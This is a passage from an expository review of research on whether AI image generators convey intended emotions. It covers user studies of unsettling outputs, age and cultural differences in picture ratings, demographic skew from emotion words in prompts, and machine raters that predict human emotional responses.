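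Participants tended to describe the pictures as either strange or extremely typical. The nostalgia picture showed a car in sunlight and shadow, with clouds and no people. A 71-year-old psychologist found it unsettling, "as if there was a murder in progress". A car is a good subject for nostalgia, so the unease seems to have come from the light and the lack of people, which can suggest either a happy memory or a crime scene.

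The picture for "love" showed one person sitting alone on a bench, with a heart in the landscape. One participant thought it looked more like solitude and said the AI had got it wrong. Another, who knew the prompt by then, suggested the picture might be about unrequited love. This participant knew from the prompt what to look for, as people did from the captions in the experiment by Lomas and colleagues.

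Users sometimes felt uneasy before they noticed the cause. One person at first missed a twisted hand because they were looking elsewhere, but reported feeling that something was wrong without being able to say what. Ratings made after a few seconds of viewing, as in the laboratory studies, may therefore miss some of these reactions.

The typical pictures communicated well, but some participants came to see them as stereotypes, especially after learning that a machine had made them. One participant immediately recognised the anger picture by its open mouth and furrowed forehead. Others saw the "house" picture as a suburban home from an American film. A designer who tries to remove everything strange from a model's pictures may end up with more pictures like these.

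Rapp and colleagues emphasise that generated pictures unsettled people even before they knew AI was involved, but the study included no photographs or human-made drawings for comparison. An empty street with long shadows might have disturbed the same psychologist if a person had painted it. The reported increase in unease after participants learned about the AI is also hard to interpret, because they were then seeing every picture for the second time and many found the maps confusing.

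### Funny poses that turned grim

People in that study judged pictures they hadn't asked for, but visitors to a public science event in 2023 made their own for *Artworks Reimagined* (Oppenlaender, Johnston and colleagues, 2024). Each visitor chose one of 60 paintings and struck a pose in front of a camera. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated a new picture from the pose, the painting's style and an automatic description of the painting. Visitors made 172 pictures that evening, and the researchers interviewed 79 adults, who saw their picture during the interview.

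Some of these visitors had a clear emotion in mind and said that the picture missed it. One said it was "supposed to be funny, and this is more grim". Another called the result "sad and gloomy" and said it did not reflect what the group had meant. A visitor who noticed unnatural hands found them disturbing, but another got a completely distorted face and still called it amazing and "a positive surprise".

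The researchers also classified how the new pictures differed from the paintings. For about a quarter of the interviewed visitors, the model had added things found in neither the painting nor the pose, such as animals, door frames or extra people. For about 8%, the model alone had clearly changed the story of the picture. These figures measure changes in content rather than emotion. One picture showed a man walking an apple on a lead, which may be strange without being sad. The researchers mention only "a few participants" whose picture had an unwanted mood, so the share with an emotional mismatch was probably below 8%.

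Oppenlaender and colleagues attribute the gloomier moods to uncanny artefacts, but missing facial expressions and the choice of painting may also have contributed. To protect visitors' privacy, the system recorded neither facial expressions nor hand movements, so the model had no information about whether a visitor was smiling. The style came from a painting, and a silly pose in the colours of a sombre painting could look grim even without artefacts. Running the same poses with cheerful and sombre paintings would show how much the choice of painting contributed.

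Visitors still rated the experience 4.58 out of 5 on average. A mismatch matters less to people playing a game with friends than to someone who needs comfort.

### Pictures that were meant to soothe

Azuaje, Liew and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the use of AI text-to-image generation to downregulate negative emotions*, tested pictures intended as a pleasant distraction from bad feelings. Their program, StoryWriter, produced a picture for each sentence of a story as people typed it. It used DM-GAN, an older type of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

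In Study 1, 388 people recalled either an upsetting event or an everyday routine and then wrote a story for at least three minutes, with or without pictures. They rated their emotions from 1 to 7 before and after writing. The table shows the average change among those who recalled an upsetting event.

| Emotion | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.72 | −0.23 |
| Sadness | −1.24 | −0.62 |
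| Anxiety | −0.61 | −0.46 |
| Stress | −0.76 | −0.59 |

The differences were statistically significant for anger and sadness but not for anxiety and stress. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so the benefit is uncertain.

The complaints came from Study 2, in which 54 people used the program and then answered open questions. Of the 31 who described the pictures with adjectives, 15 chose words like "scary", "unsettling" or "creepy". Twelve called them interesting or imaginative, and only one called them relaxing, the description closest to what the researchers wanted. Eight people disliked the pictures so much that they avoided looking at them. One described human body parts stacked together with parts of animals.

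These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A grotesque picture might distract someone from a sad memory, and the ratings in Study 1 included anxiety but not disgust or unease. Alternatively, the writing may have helped and the pictures added little. In Study 2, people who felt better mostly credited the writing, while those who attributed a change in mood to the pictures tended to report feeling worse.

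StoryWriter is an odd case of mismatch because the researchers hoped its pictures would soothe users but gave the model only the user's sentence. An accurate picture of a frightening sentence would therefore have been frightening. But users also judged the pictures against their stories, and on average they considered only about 27% of the pictures suitable.

At least one user, a 22-year-old man, changed his intention in response to the pictures. He had planned to write about a "simple romantic morning" but made the story darker and more fantastical. Comparing the pictures only with his finished story would therefore have overstated how well they matched his original intention.

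### What newer models fix

Most of these reports concern older models. DM-GAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5 often produced melted faces and tangled fingers, so a study that finds their images creepy is of little use for judging products in 2026. Ramaswamy and Chockler write that faces from FLUX, a more recent family of models, don't look AI-generated at first glance. Hands have improved less reliably, and even GPT-Image-2 had trouble with them in preliminary tests with children's-book scenes.

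Repeated editing could bring some distortion back. Ramaswamy and Chockler started from 16 photographs of students and had FLUX.1-dev remake each face ten times, each time from the previous version. The median departure from a set of classical facial proportions rose from 28 for the photographs to 36.3 after four rounds, then levelled off. This may not mean that the faces looked odd, since the formula uses raw distances, so a face that fills more of the picture will score higher. The researchers plan to ask people about such faces but have not yet done so.

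A face can be free of defects and still show the wrong emotion. Lawrence (2025), in *How do the Socio-Cognitive Impacts of Real vs. AI-Generated Facial Expressions*, compared faces from a version of Stable Diffusion with photographs. Participants rated each face on scales for six emotions, and a face counted as correct if the intended emotion received the highest rating. The generated faces were generally correct less often and looked less intense, with some exceptions depending on the race and gender of the face.

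In a picture book, a wrong expression can matter more than an extra finger. Shipman (2025) describes research on what children and parents want from AI-generated story pictures, published under a title that begins "They all look mad with each other". The researchers found that whether some kinds of error cause problems for families depends on the story. Angry-looking characters, for example, might suit a story about a quarrel but spoil one about making friends. The researchers recommend that experts screen the pictures before publication.

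Better rendering may not stop viewers from mistaking sleep for death. A perfectly realistic picture of a pale man lying on his back with his eyes closed is still ambiguous. Realism could even make the mistake more likely, because viewers who might dismiss grey skin as a generator's error in a clumsy picture would attribute it to the man's condition in a flawless one.

### When the author is also the judge

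Someone who makes a picture of their own feelings knows the intended emotion better than any rater. *Studying Self-Care with Generative AI Tools* (2024) describes two people who used an image generator as a mood diary. One, who had a history of poor mental health, had tried writing his moods down but found he could express them better by experimenting with subjects, colours and artists' styles. Both were frustrated when pictures had little to do with their prompts, but reworking the prompts helped them work out how they felt.

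That was useful for the two diarists, but it makes success hard to measure. The intended emotion may have been vague at the start and become clear only when a picture seemed right. A high rating at the end would then show that the picture matched the intended emotion, but the person's intention may have changed to fit the picture.

In a larger test, twenty Chinese students at British universities wrote 100 descriptions of their own mental distress. GPT-4o expanded each description using four templates, based on roles such as illustrator, and each expanded version produced one picture. The students then scored how much each of the 400 pictures helped them express what they had felt. The choice of template made a substantial difference to the scores, and the illustrator template scored highest. Since all four templates started from the same student description, some of the failures probably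 arose in the rewriting and not in the students' ability to describe their feelings.

A student might find a picture helpful because it shows the right situation, such as an empty dormitory room, even if its mood does not quite match the emotion. The students also knew what they had felt, so they could recognise the feeling in a picture that would not convey it to a stranger.

*MentalImager* (2024) describes a tool that generates pictures to accompany posts by people seeking support in online mental health communities. The paper reports that Stable Diffusion could produce pictures relevant to both the topic and the emotion of a post, although users had concerns about the style and quality. Posts made with the tool also seemed to draw more empathy from readers and make them more willing to reply. For someone asking for help, that response may matter more than whether readers can name the exact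 emotion in the picture.

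## Age and culture: who is looking and who is drawn

Most of the ratings described so far came from fairly young adults, often in a single country, so they may not predict how people in a Texas retirement home or a Nairobi clinic will react to a picture. Age and culture also matter inside the picture, because an emotion word in a prompt can change the age, gender and ethnicity of the person the model draws.

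### How older and younger people rate the same photographs

In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the individual ratings behind OASIS, a set of 900 photographs published by Kurdi and colleagues. They mainly wanted to test whether machine raters can imitate viewers of a given age, so they needed to know how real people of different ages had rated each photograph. The 822 raters were aged 18 to 74. Each rated one of four lists of 225 photographs for either valence or arousal, on a seven-point scale.

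Across all the photographs, people aged 60 or older rated valence 0.11 points higher on average than people aged 18 to 29 did. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.29, so there may be no overall difference.

Only 41 of the raters were 60 or older, and 25 of those rated valence. They were split across four lists, so about six of them rated each photograph. If their ratings vary as much as everyone's did (a standard deviation of about 1.09), the average of six ratings has a standard error of $1.09/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.45. The older group's true average for a photograph could easily be most of a point away from the observed one.

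Ridoy and colleagues therefore estimated the age differences for single photographs with a model that uses raters of all ages:

$$y_{pi} = \alpha + \beta z_p + u_p + v_i + s_i z_p + \varepsilon_{pi}.$$

Here $y_{pi}$ is person $p$'s rating of photograph $i$, and $z_p$ is the person's age, measured in standard deviations from the average age. The term $\beta z_p$ is the general trend with age, $u_p$ allows for people who rate everything high or low, and $v_i$ allows for photographs that everyone likes or dislikes. The quantity of interest, $s_i$, is how much the age trend for photograph $i$ differs from the general trend. Each of the four lists has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model assumes the $s_i$ follow a bell curve, which pulls weakly supported estimates towards the general trend.

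With this method, they detected an age difference specific to the photograph for 691 of the 900 photographs in valence, but for only 59 in arousal. The more pleasant a photograph was on average, the more its valence rating tended to rise with the rater's age. Average pleasantness alone accounts for 81% of the variation in the valence age differences.

The older raters may not be typical of people their age, since they were Americans who did paid tasks online. The data also can't separate the effects of aging from those of growing up in an earlier generation. The pictures were photographs, and older people might react differently to generated ones.

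### Opposite differences that cancel out

OASIS marks 167 photographs as sensitive. On average, raters found 54 of these pleasant, mostly nudity and erotic scenes, and 113 unpleasant, such as scenes of violence, injury and death. The age group that rated the pleasant photographs higher on average rated the unpleasant ones lower. In the table, each average difference is multiplied by the number of photographs to give the difference for the whole set.

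| Sensitive photographs | Number | Older minus younger | Number × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 54 | +0.443 | +23.9 |
| Unpleasant | 113 | −0.231 | −26.1 |
| All | 167 | −0.013 | −2.2 |

The two age groups' averages over the whole set are practically equal, but they hide differences between the groups. The older group rated the erotic photographs higher and the violent ones lower. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because there were so few older raters. For the pleasant photographs, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.86.

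Pooling viewers can also hide a difference between groups, especially when one group is small. If people under 60 rate a picture 5 and older people rate it 3, the ratings will average 4.9 in a sample where 5% are 60 or older, as in OASIS. Tuning a generator to raise that average would favor the younger group almost entirely.

### What a difference between groups may mean

The older raters may really have enjoyed the pleasant photographs more, but they may also have used the scale differently. Suppose two groups feel the same, but one gives answers 20% further from the midpoint of 4. If the first group rates one photograph 6 and another 2, the second group will rate them 6.4 and 1.6. This would produce much the same pattern as in OASIS, where the age differences depend mostly on how pleasant the photograph is. Ridoy and colleagues cite a 2008 study of IAPS pictures by Grühn and Scheibe, whose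 title includes the question of whether ratings become more extreme with age.

Stretching the scale does not change the order of the photographs, so asking people which of two photographs they find more pleasant would help to separate differences in feeling from differences in how people use the scale. Some differences would probably remain. After removing the effect of pleasantness, Ridoy and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.595 with the age differences they measured. Squaring this gives 0.35, so about a third of the remaining variation seems to be real and the rest noise.

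Translation also makes it harder to compare countries. If the usual translation of "fear" also covers worry, people who speak that language may choose it more often without being any more frightened. Running a study in English everywhere avoids translating the questionnaire, but then some people have to match their feelings to words like "awe" in a second language. The cartoon figures of the Self-Assessment Manikin rely less on words but, unlike a list of emotions, can't distinguish awe from excitement.

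Familiarity with generated pictures may also affect how people judge them. *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures* (Saladie, Llorente and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 402 people in Spain aged 18 to 29 who had no diagnosed mental health condition. On favourable questions, such as which pictures showed depression most realistically, AI pictures received 30% of the choices from people who knew which pictures were generated and 48% from people who did not. If one age group or country is better at spotting generated pictures, it may judge them differently for that reason alone, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in emotional response.

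### How narrow the rater samples are

Many normative ratings come from groups too narrow for comparisons by age or culture. Of the 204 people who rated NAPS, 123 were Polish, according to *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, and Ridoy and colleagues give the raters' average age as 23.9. Chiu and colleagues used only young Cantonese speakers, and Xing and colleagues don't state the age or country of the people their success rates are based on.

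Normative ratings do not always hold in other countries. When researchers repeated the IAPS ratings elsewhere, the results were generally similar in Western countries but less so in Asian ones.

LAI-GAI, the library of generated pictures, has a much broader sample of 2,470 people from 58 countries, but the average age in each of its six studies was between 31 and 35, and all participants were Prolific users who could answer in English. People who meet those conditions in Kenya and Poland may have more in common with each other than with older people in their own countries.

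### Pictures adapted to the viewer's culture

For LAI-GAI, Behnke and colleagues tested whether pictures work better when they match the viewer's culture. They selected six pictures for each emotion and had ChatGPT write prompts that adapted them to African, Asian, Latin American, and European or North American settings. Researchers from those regions checked the results, and the team corrected about a third of the pictures. The team later added versions for India and for Arabic-speaking countries. These categories are broad, and the list of Arabic-speaking nationalities includes Iran, where most people speak Persian.

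In Studies 3 and 4, 1,001 people rated pictures adapted to their own region and pictures adapted to other regions. On the scale from 1 to 7, the intended emotion averaged 4.70 for the matching pictures and 4.61 for the others. The difference of 0.09 is statistically reliable (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14) but very small (Cohen's d = 0.05), and well below the 0.32 points that people typically noticed.

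The largest gains from matching were 0.22 points for attachment love and 0.20 for amusement. Only the gain for attachment love exceeded the difference people noticed, and just barely. Joy and neutral hardly changed, and nurturant love was slightly weaker in the matching pictures.

When people in Study 3 compared matching and non-matching versions side by side, "the same" was the most common answer on every measure. Among those who saw a difference, significantly more thought the matching version evoked stronger nurturant love, although the non-matching version had received slightly higher ratings for it. With effects this small, how people are asked can change the direction of the result.

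Behnke and colleagues suggest that people around the world now see similar pictures, or that emotional reactions are more universal than they had expected. They rightly draw no firm conclusion, because the comparison can't show whether cultures react alike. It compares each person's ratings of matching pictures with the same person's ratings of other pictures, so if people in one region felt every emotion a full point more strongly than people elsewhere, that difference would cancel out.

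A more direct test would compare how people from different regions rated the same generated picture. The data already exist, since Nowicki and colleagues used the ages, sexes and countries of LAI-GAI raters in their tests of machine raters. Researchers could also use these data to compare older and younger raters.

Adapting clothes, faces and buildings also leaves the idea of the scene unchanged. Behnke and colleagues point out that people in some places may find the idea of a companion animal unacceptable. A picture of a family hugging a dog might then fail to evoke affection even if the family looked local, and the author would need a different scene.

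### The same scene with a different person

Studies 5 and 6 varied the person in the picture instead of matching the picture to the viewer. Study 5 had 224 people rate 51 pairs of pictures, each pair showing the same scene once with a man and once with a woman. Study 6 had 360 people rate scenes in versions with a child, an adult or an older adult. All the raters were adults, so the study can't show how children react.

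The intended emotion averaged 4.30 for the pictures of women and 4.29 for the pictures of men. The table gives some of the averages by age.

| Intended emotion | Child | Adult | Older adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emotions | 4.44 | 4.55 | 4.44 |
| Amusement | 3.87 | 3.75 | 3.42 |
| Disgust | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.49 |
| Fear | 4.47 | 4.80 | 4.65 |
| Joy | 5.09 | 5.01 | 4.89 |
| Sadness | 5.06 | 4.85 | 4.85 |

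Behnke and colleagues conclude that changing the person shown preserved the emotional effect. This seems right on average, but the evidence is weaker for age than for sex. In their statistical model, the difference between adult and child versions could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.43 points, which includes differences people would notice.

Amusement seems to depend on the person drawn more than most emotions do. It was 0.45 points stronger with a child than with an older adult, and 0.43 points stronger with a woman than with a man. Perhaps viewers laugh at a child covered in flour but worry about an old man who is. But each emotion had only about five scenes, so one oddly drawn older man could account for much of the gap.

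### How emotion words change who appears

Behnke and colleagues controlled the age and sex of the person. When a user types only "an angry person", the prompt specifies neither, and the emotion word affects which age and sex the model produces. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, gave eight models the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing", using six emotion words and a neutral version without one. Four models came from Western developers (FLUX-Schnell, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SANA) and four from Chinese developers (Hunyuan, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1). Each model made 1,000 faces per prompt, 56,000 in all.

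A program called FairFace estimated the age, gender and race of each face. Even without an emotion word, people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces from six of the models. To measure how much an emotion word changed the mix of people, Wei and colleagues used the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|,$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of faces in group $i$ with and without the emotion word. A value of 0 means that the mix stayed the same, and 1 means that it changed completely. The table gives the average change across age, gender and race. The last column shows the share of faces that another set of programs classed as low in attractiveness, which was 3.4% for the neutral prompt.

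| Word in the prompt | Average change (TVD) | Low attractiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.17 | 4.3 |
| Sad | 0.24 | 20.6 |
| Surprised | 0.27 | 20.4 |
| Fearful | 0.31 | 27.2 |
| Disgusted | 0.38 | 46.0 |
| Angry | 0.48 | 17.3 |

"Angry" changed the mix of faces most. The share aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, while the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. That leaves at most 5.8% aged 60 or older, although the paper's title refers to "grumpy old men". "Disgusted" raised the share of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%.

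All four unpleasant emotions increased the share of men. On average, about 58% of the neutral faces were male, compared with 74% of the sad ones and 73% of the fearful ones. This pattern only partly matches human stereotypes, since people tend to associate anger and disgust with men but sadness and fear with women. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models learned a cruder link between unpleasant emotions and older White men from their training data, though they did not examine those data.

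Frowning might make a face look older to software, so Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on faces generated with a stated age, gender and race for each emotion. It still recognised the broad age groups well. The attractiveness result is less secure, because they tested those programs only on faces generated as "attractive" or "plain". That doesn't show whether the programs rate a face as less attractive when it has a wrinkled nose or a twisted mouth, so some of the 46% for disgust may reflect only the expression that the prompt asked for.

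The fear result also leaves out some pictures. Several models often drew frightened people covering their faces with both hands, and the researchers replaced any picture in which the software could not find a face.

### Chinese and Western models

Wei and colleagues found little difference between the Chinese and Western models as groups. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For gender under the neutral prompt, the divergence between the average Western and average Chinese distributions was 0.006. Pairs of Western models differed by 0.30 on average, and pairs of Chinese models by 0.13.

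This comparison exaggerates how alike the two groups are, because averaging hides differences between models. SANA drew 95% women and Proteus 3%, but the Western average was 38%, close to the Chinese average of 47%. Comparing individual models is fairer. The average divergence between one Western and one Chinese model, calculated from the published gender shares, is about 0.17, which lies between the two within-group figures. The conclusion therefore still holds for gender, and knowing a model's region helps little in predicting its mix of men and women. However, four models from each region are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

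The differences between individual models matter more to users. About 90% of Hunyuan's neutral faces were Asian, while most of the Chinese models drew a smaller share of Asian faces than China's population has. Writing the prompt in Chinese did not correct this underrepresentation, and three of the models, including Hunyuan, drew more White faces for the Chinese prompt than for the English one. Kolors drew 46% women for the English prompt but 0.3% for the Chinese one, even though the Chinese wording did not specify a gender. Testing a model only in English may therefore give a poor idea of what Chinese-speaking users see.

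### Older people and people with dementia

In *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*, Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025) did not find that "older" produces angry faces, even though "angry" produces older faces. They generated 528 portraits with DALL-E 3 and 528 with Midjourney 6, using prompts for an older person, a person with dementia, or simply a person. Four researchers classified the facial expressions without knowing the prompt or the model.

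| Prompt | Negative expression, DALL-E 3 (%) | Negative expression, Midjourney (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person, man or woman | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Older or elderly person | 4.7 | 12.8 |
| Person with dementia | 34.2 | 23.2 |

DALL-E 3 gave positive expressions to 36.9% of its portraits of older people, compared with 12.4% of the control portraits of people in general. Some of these percentages use group sizes that do not match the number of pictures listed for each prompt, but the discrepancy is too small to explain the result for dementia.

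Wei and colleagues tested different models, but the two findings could both hold within one model. Most of its angry faces could be middle-aged even if most of its middle-aged faces were calm.

The wording of prompts about dementia seemed to affect the expressions shown. With DALL-E 3, "with dementia" produced more negative expressions than "living with dementia", while "living with Alzheimer's disease" produced about as few negative expressions as the prompts for older people. Osinga and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, and each exact prompt had only 16 pictures per model, but trying a different wording takes an author very little effort.

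Earlier evidence that image generators make older people look unhappy is weaker than it appears. In *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025) gave DALL-E 2 the same 31 prompts in 2022 and 2023, including "dementia" and "frail older adult". They write in their discussion that negative emotions prevailed over positive and neutral ones, but in their results they report no significant difference between the three in either year.

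Eight of the ten people who classified those pictures were medical students. A student might read a lined, relaxed face as sad when a 75-year-old would call it calm. Martens and colleagues recommend including older adults among the evaluators, which would help test this.

### Depression, judged by people who have it

Besides the 402 young people, Saladie and colleagues surveyed 390 people with a diagnosis of depression. Everyone saw 15 pictures from Spanish newspapers and 15 that older generators, such as DALL-E 2, had made from the single word "depression". For each of seven questions, people could choose up to five pictures. Four questions were favourable, such as which pictures were most appropriate, and three were unfavourable, such as which were most stereotyped. Only one of the two versions of the survey identified the AI pictures. The table shows the percentage of choices that went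 to AI pictures.

| Group | Favourable questions | Unfavourable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, told which were AI | 35.0 | 43.7 |
| Depression, not told | 56.4 | 61.9 |
| Young people, told which were AI | 29.6 | 43.9 |
| Young people, not told | 48.0 | 60.8 |

Saladie and colleagues conclude that people saw the AI pictures as more stereotyped and stigmatising, and the newspaper pictures as more appropriate and realistic. The table only partly supports this. People with depression who did not know the pictures' origin chose AI pictures more often both as realistic or appropriate and as harmful. In all four groups, though, AI pictures made up a larger share of the unfavourable choices than of the favourable ones, by 5 to 14 percentage points.

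The researchers attribute the effect of the labels to prejudice against AI. Prejudice would explain why people who knew the pictures' origin chose AI pictures less often for favourable questions. But it should also have made them choose AI pictures more often for unfavourable questions, and they chose them less often for those too. Perhaps people who knew that a picture was generated didn't take it seriously as an answer to any question.

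For the favourable questions, people with depression most often chose pictures of a seated woman hiding her face in her arms, whether or not they knew the pictures' origin. Mental health associations advise against showing people alone with their faces covered, so a picture can evidently feel true to people with depression and still repeat a convention that campaigners want to end. When asked how to illustrate depression better, both groups most often chose the advice that depression has many degrees and no single picture can show them all.

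*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures of people with mental disorders from Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. Automatic analysis rated Stable Diffusion XL's pictures as more negative, but human judges thought DALL-E 3's were more negative. The researchers noticed that DALL-E 3 drew richer scenes, whose details can deepen the emotion but also reinforce stereotypes.

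### When a skewed depiction is an emotional mismatch

A picture of a furious White man of fifty conveys the right emotion when someone has asked for an angry person. But if a thousand such requests nearly always produce men like him, the model is biased in whom it depicts. No single portrait can reveal this bias, and a test of perceived emotion wouldn't detect it because all thousand images would pass.

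The skew becomes an emotional mismatch when it gives the image a different feeling from the one the author wanted. Someone preparing a leaflet for families might type "a woman with dementia" and hope for a warm portrait. A frightened face would then be a mismatch, even though the prompt named no emotion, but it could suit an article about the distress that dementia causes. The 34% that Osinga and colleagues found for DALL-E 3 shows a strong association, but nobody has established how often people with dementia would look unhappy in real portraits, so it is unclear how far the figure departs from reality.

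An unrequested change in the person shown might also alter what viewers feel, though the LAI-GAI ratings suggest that this effect is usually small, with amusement a possible exception. Wei and colleagues measured who appeared in the pictures but did not ask people which emotions the faces showed, so their study can't settle the matter. A follow-up could ask viewers to name the emotion in the study's angry faces and compare the answers for younger and older faces, which would show whether the shift in age helps or harms recognition.

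A picture can also express the intended emotion but evoke the wrong one in the people it depicts. A charity might use a crouching figure in a dark corridor to express despair and make readers feel compassion. Some readers with depression may feel ashamed or angry instead. Saladie and colleagues asked participants which pictures could affect people with depression badly, but not what they felt while looking at the pictures, so the survey can't show how common this reaction is.

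Balancing the ages, genders and ethnicities in a model's portraits of people with dementia would not necessarily change their expressions, and a third of the faces might still look unhappy.

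## Whether machines can predict what viewers feel

Fifteen people judged each of the 6,400 pictures in the EmoGenie study. A developer could hardly repeat that for every new version of a generator, so machine raters, programs that predict how people would rate a picture, are an attractive alternative. Mehta and Buntain's fear audit relied on one, and developers can also use them to train generators. Both uses depend on how closely the machine's scores follow those of human viewers.

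### How a program arrives at a rating

One kind of machine rater learns from pictures that people have already rated. Commonly, an existing network such as CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a small model is fitted to convert those numbers into a label or a rating. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) reports that predictions from CLIP's numbers accounted for 86.5% of the variation in valence and 80.7% in arousal across 1,544 pictures. These figures are high, but a predictor fitted to built environments may do badly on other subjects, such as spiders.

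A vision-language model can rate pictures without such fitting. The researcher gives it the picture and a description of the scale, then asks for a number. The answer can change from one attempt to the next, so Nowicki and colleagues collected 50 answers for each picture and scale, about as many as there were human raters, and averaged them.

The third method ignores the model's written answer. Before a vision-language model produces a word, it computes a score for every word it could use. To rate arousal, Xing and colleagues took the scores for "calm" ($\ell^-$) and "excited" ($\ell^+$) and converted them into a probability and then a rating from 1 to 9:

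$$p = \frac{e^{\ell^+}}{e^{\ell^-} + e^{\ell^+}}, \qquad \text{rating} = 1 + 8p.$$

If "excited" scores 2 and "calm" scores 1, $p$ is 0.73 and the rating is about 6.8.

The result depends on the choice of words. Xing and colleagues used "poor" and "good" for valence, so a beautifully lit photograph of something horrible might score too high. For dominance they used "submissive" and "dominant", which could describe a person in the picture as easily as the viewer's sense of control.

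### Rank correlation

To compare a machine with people, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. They number the pictures from lowest to highest by average human rating, number them again by machine rating, and correlate the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $d$ is the difference between a picture's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

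Here is a made-up example with fear ratings on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Picture | People | Machine | Rank, people | Rank, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Foggy lake | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty corridor | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Snarling dog | 5.1 | 7.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Man with a knife | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5 | 5 |

Every $d$ is zero, so the rank correlation is 1. If the machine had swapped the ranks of the dog and the man with the knife, it would have been 0.9. But every machine score is too high, by 1.94 points on average. A psychologist who wanted pictures with a fear rating above 5 would keep two using people's ratings and three using the machine's.

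The more familiar Pearson correlation uses the ratings themselves instead of their ranks, and it is also unaffected by a constant error. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the two ratings, does reflect such an error.

### EmoGenie's machine raters

Xing and colleagues tested seven general-purpose open models on about 500 generated pictures for each scale. The table gives their rank correlations with the average human ratings, along with those of two models tuned for emotion, EEmo-Logic and EmoProbe. EEmo-Logic is an earlier model trained for this kind of task on other data. Xing's team built EmoProbe from InternVL3.5-8B.

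| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general models (range) | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.23 to 0.39 | −0.17 to 0.20 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.707 | 0.295 | 0.012 |
| EEmo-Logic | 0.790 | 0.429 | 0.513 |
| EmoProbe, first stage only | 0.729 | 0.404 | 0.142 |
| EmoProbe, both stages | 0.836 | 0.481 | 0.628 |

The general models order pictures fairly well by pleasantness, poorly by arousal and hardly at all by dominance. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored −0.17 for dominance. With 480 test pictures, chance would rarely produce a value more than 0.09 from zero, so this model did tend to reverse the order. It may have rated how overpowering the scene was, whereas the scale measures how much in control the viewer feels. All seven models are small, so larger ones might do better on the same pictures.

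EmoProbe's training had two stages. The first used 72,000 questions that the team derived from the human judgments, such as which emotion a picture evokes or which of two pictures is more arousing. Training made the correct answers more probable. The second stage taught the model to give ratings. EmoProbe writes a number, and a small added network for each scale reads the model's internal state at that number and outputs a rating. This stage minimises

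$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 1.5\,(L_V + L_A + L_D) + 1.5\,L_{\text{quality}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ penalises wrong wording and each of the other terms is the average squared error on one scale: valence, arousal, dominance or visual quality.

Most of the improvement in dominance came with the second stage. Some of it may come from a better way of extracting the score rather than better assessment of the pictures, because the first-stage model's scores were still obtained with the two-word method. But EEmo-Logic's result of 0.513 suggests that a model can learn something about dominance without training on EmoGenie's own ratings.

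The test was also fairly easy for EmoProbe. Its training and test scores came from the same rating exercise, and all eight generators had produced pictures for every prompt. Xing and colleagues kept test pictures out of the training set but do not say whether they also kept test prompts out. EmoProbe may therefore have trained on several generators' pictures of the graffiti wall before rating another picture of it. A test with new prompts, a new generator and new raters would be harder.

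Training reduced accuracy on questions about the emotion a person in a single picture expressed. InternVL3.5-8B answered 90% of these questions correctly, while EmoProbe answered 76%. For evoked emotion, accuracy rose slightly, from 71% to 75%. EmoProbe was better at comparisons. It correctly answered 87% of the questions about how well two pictures matched a target evoked emotion, and 89% for expressed emotion.

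### GPT-4 Turbo and the snakes

In an earlier test, *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues (2025) had one model, GPT-4 Turbo, rate valence and arousal from 0 to 100 for the 730 pictures in the Geneva Affective Picture Database (GAPED), which psychologists had already validated. Sixty psychology students had supplied the human ratings. The Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and the students' was 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal, with average errors of 10.5 and 11.1 points. Adding 14 rated pictures to the prompt as examples raised the correlation for arousal to 0.80 but left the one for valence about the same.

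Much of the 0.87 comes from telling one kind of picture from another. GAPED contains pictures of babies, landscapes, household objects, mistreated animals, human rights abuses, snakes and spiders. The students' average valence rating was 89.6 for the pleasant group and 21.3 for the mistreated animals, so a model that can recognise a baby or an injured dog will do well.

Within a group, the results were much weaker. When the researchers reduced valence to negative, neutral or positive, GPT-4 Turbo classified 57% of the snakes and 65% of the spiders correctly. Calling every snake neutral would have been right 59% of the time, and calling every spider negative 72%. This matters because someone choosing between four generated versions of a scene needs a rater that can tell similar pictures apart.

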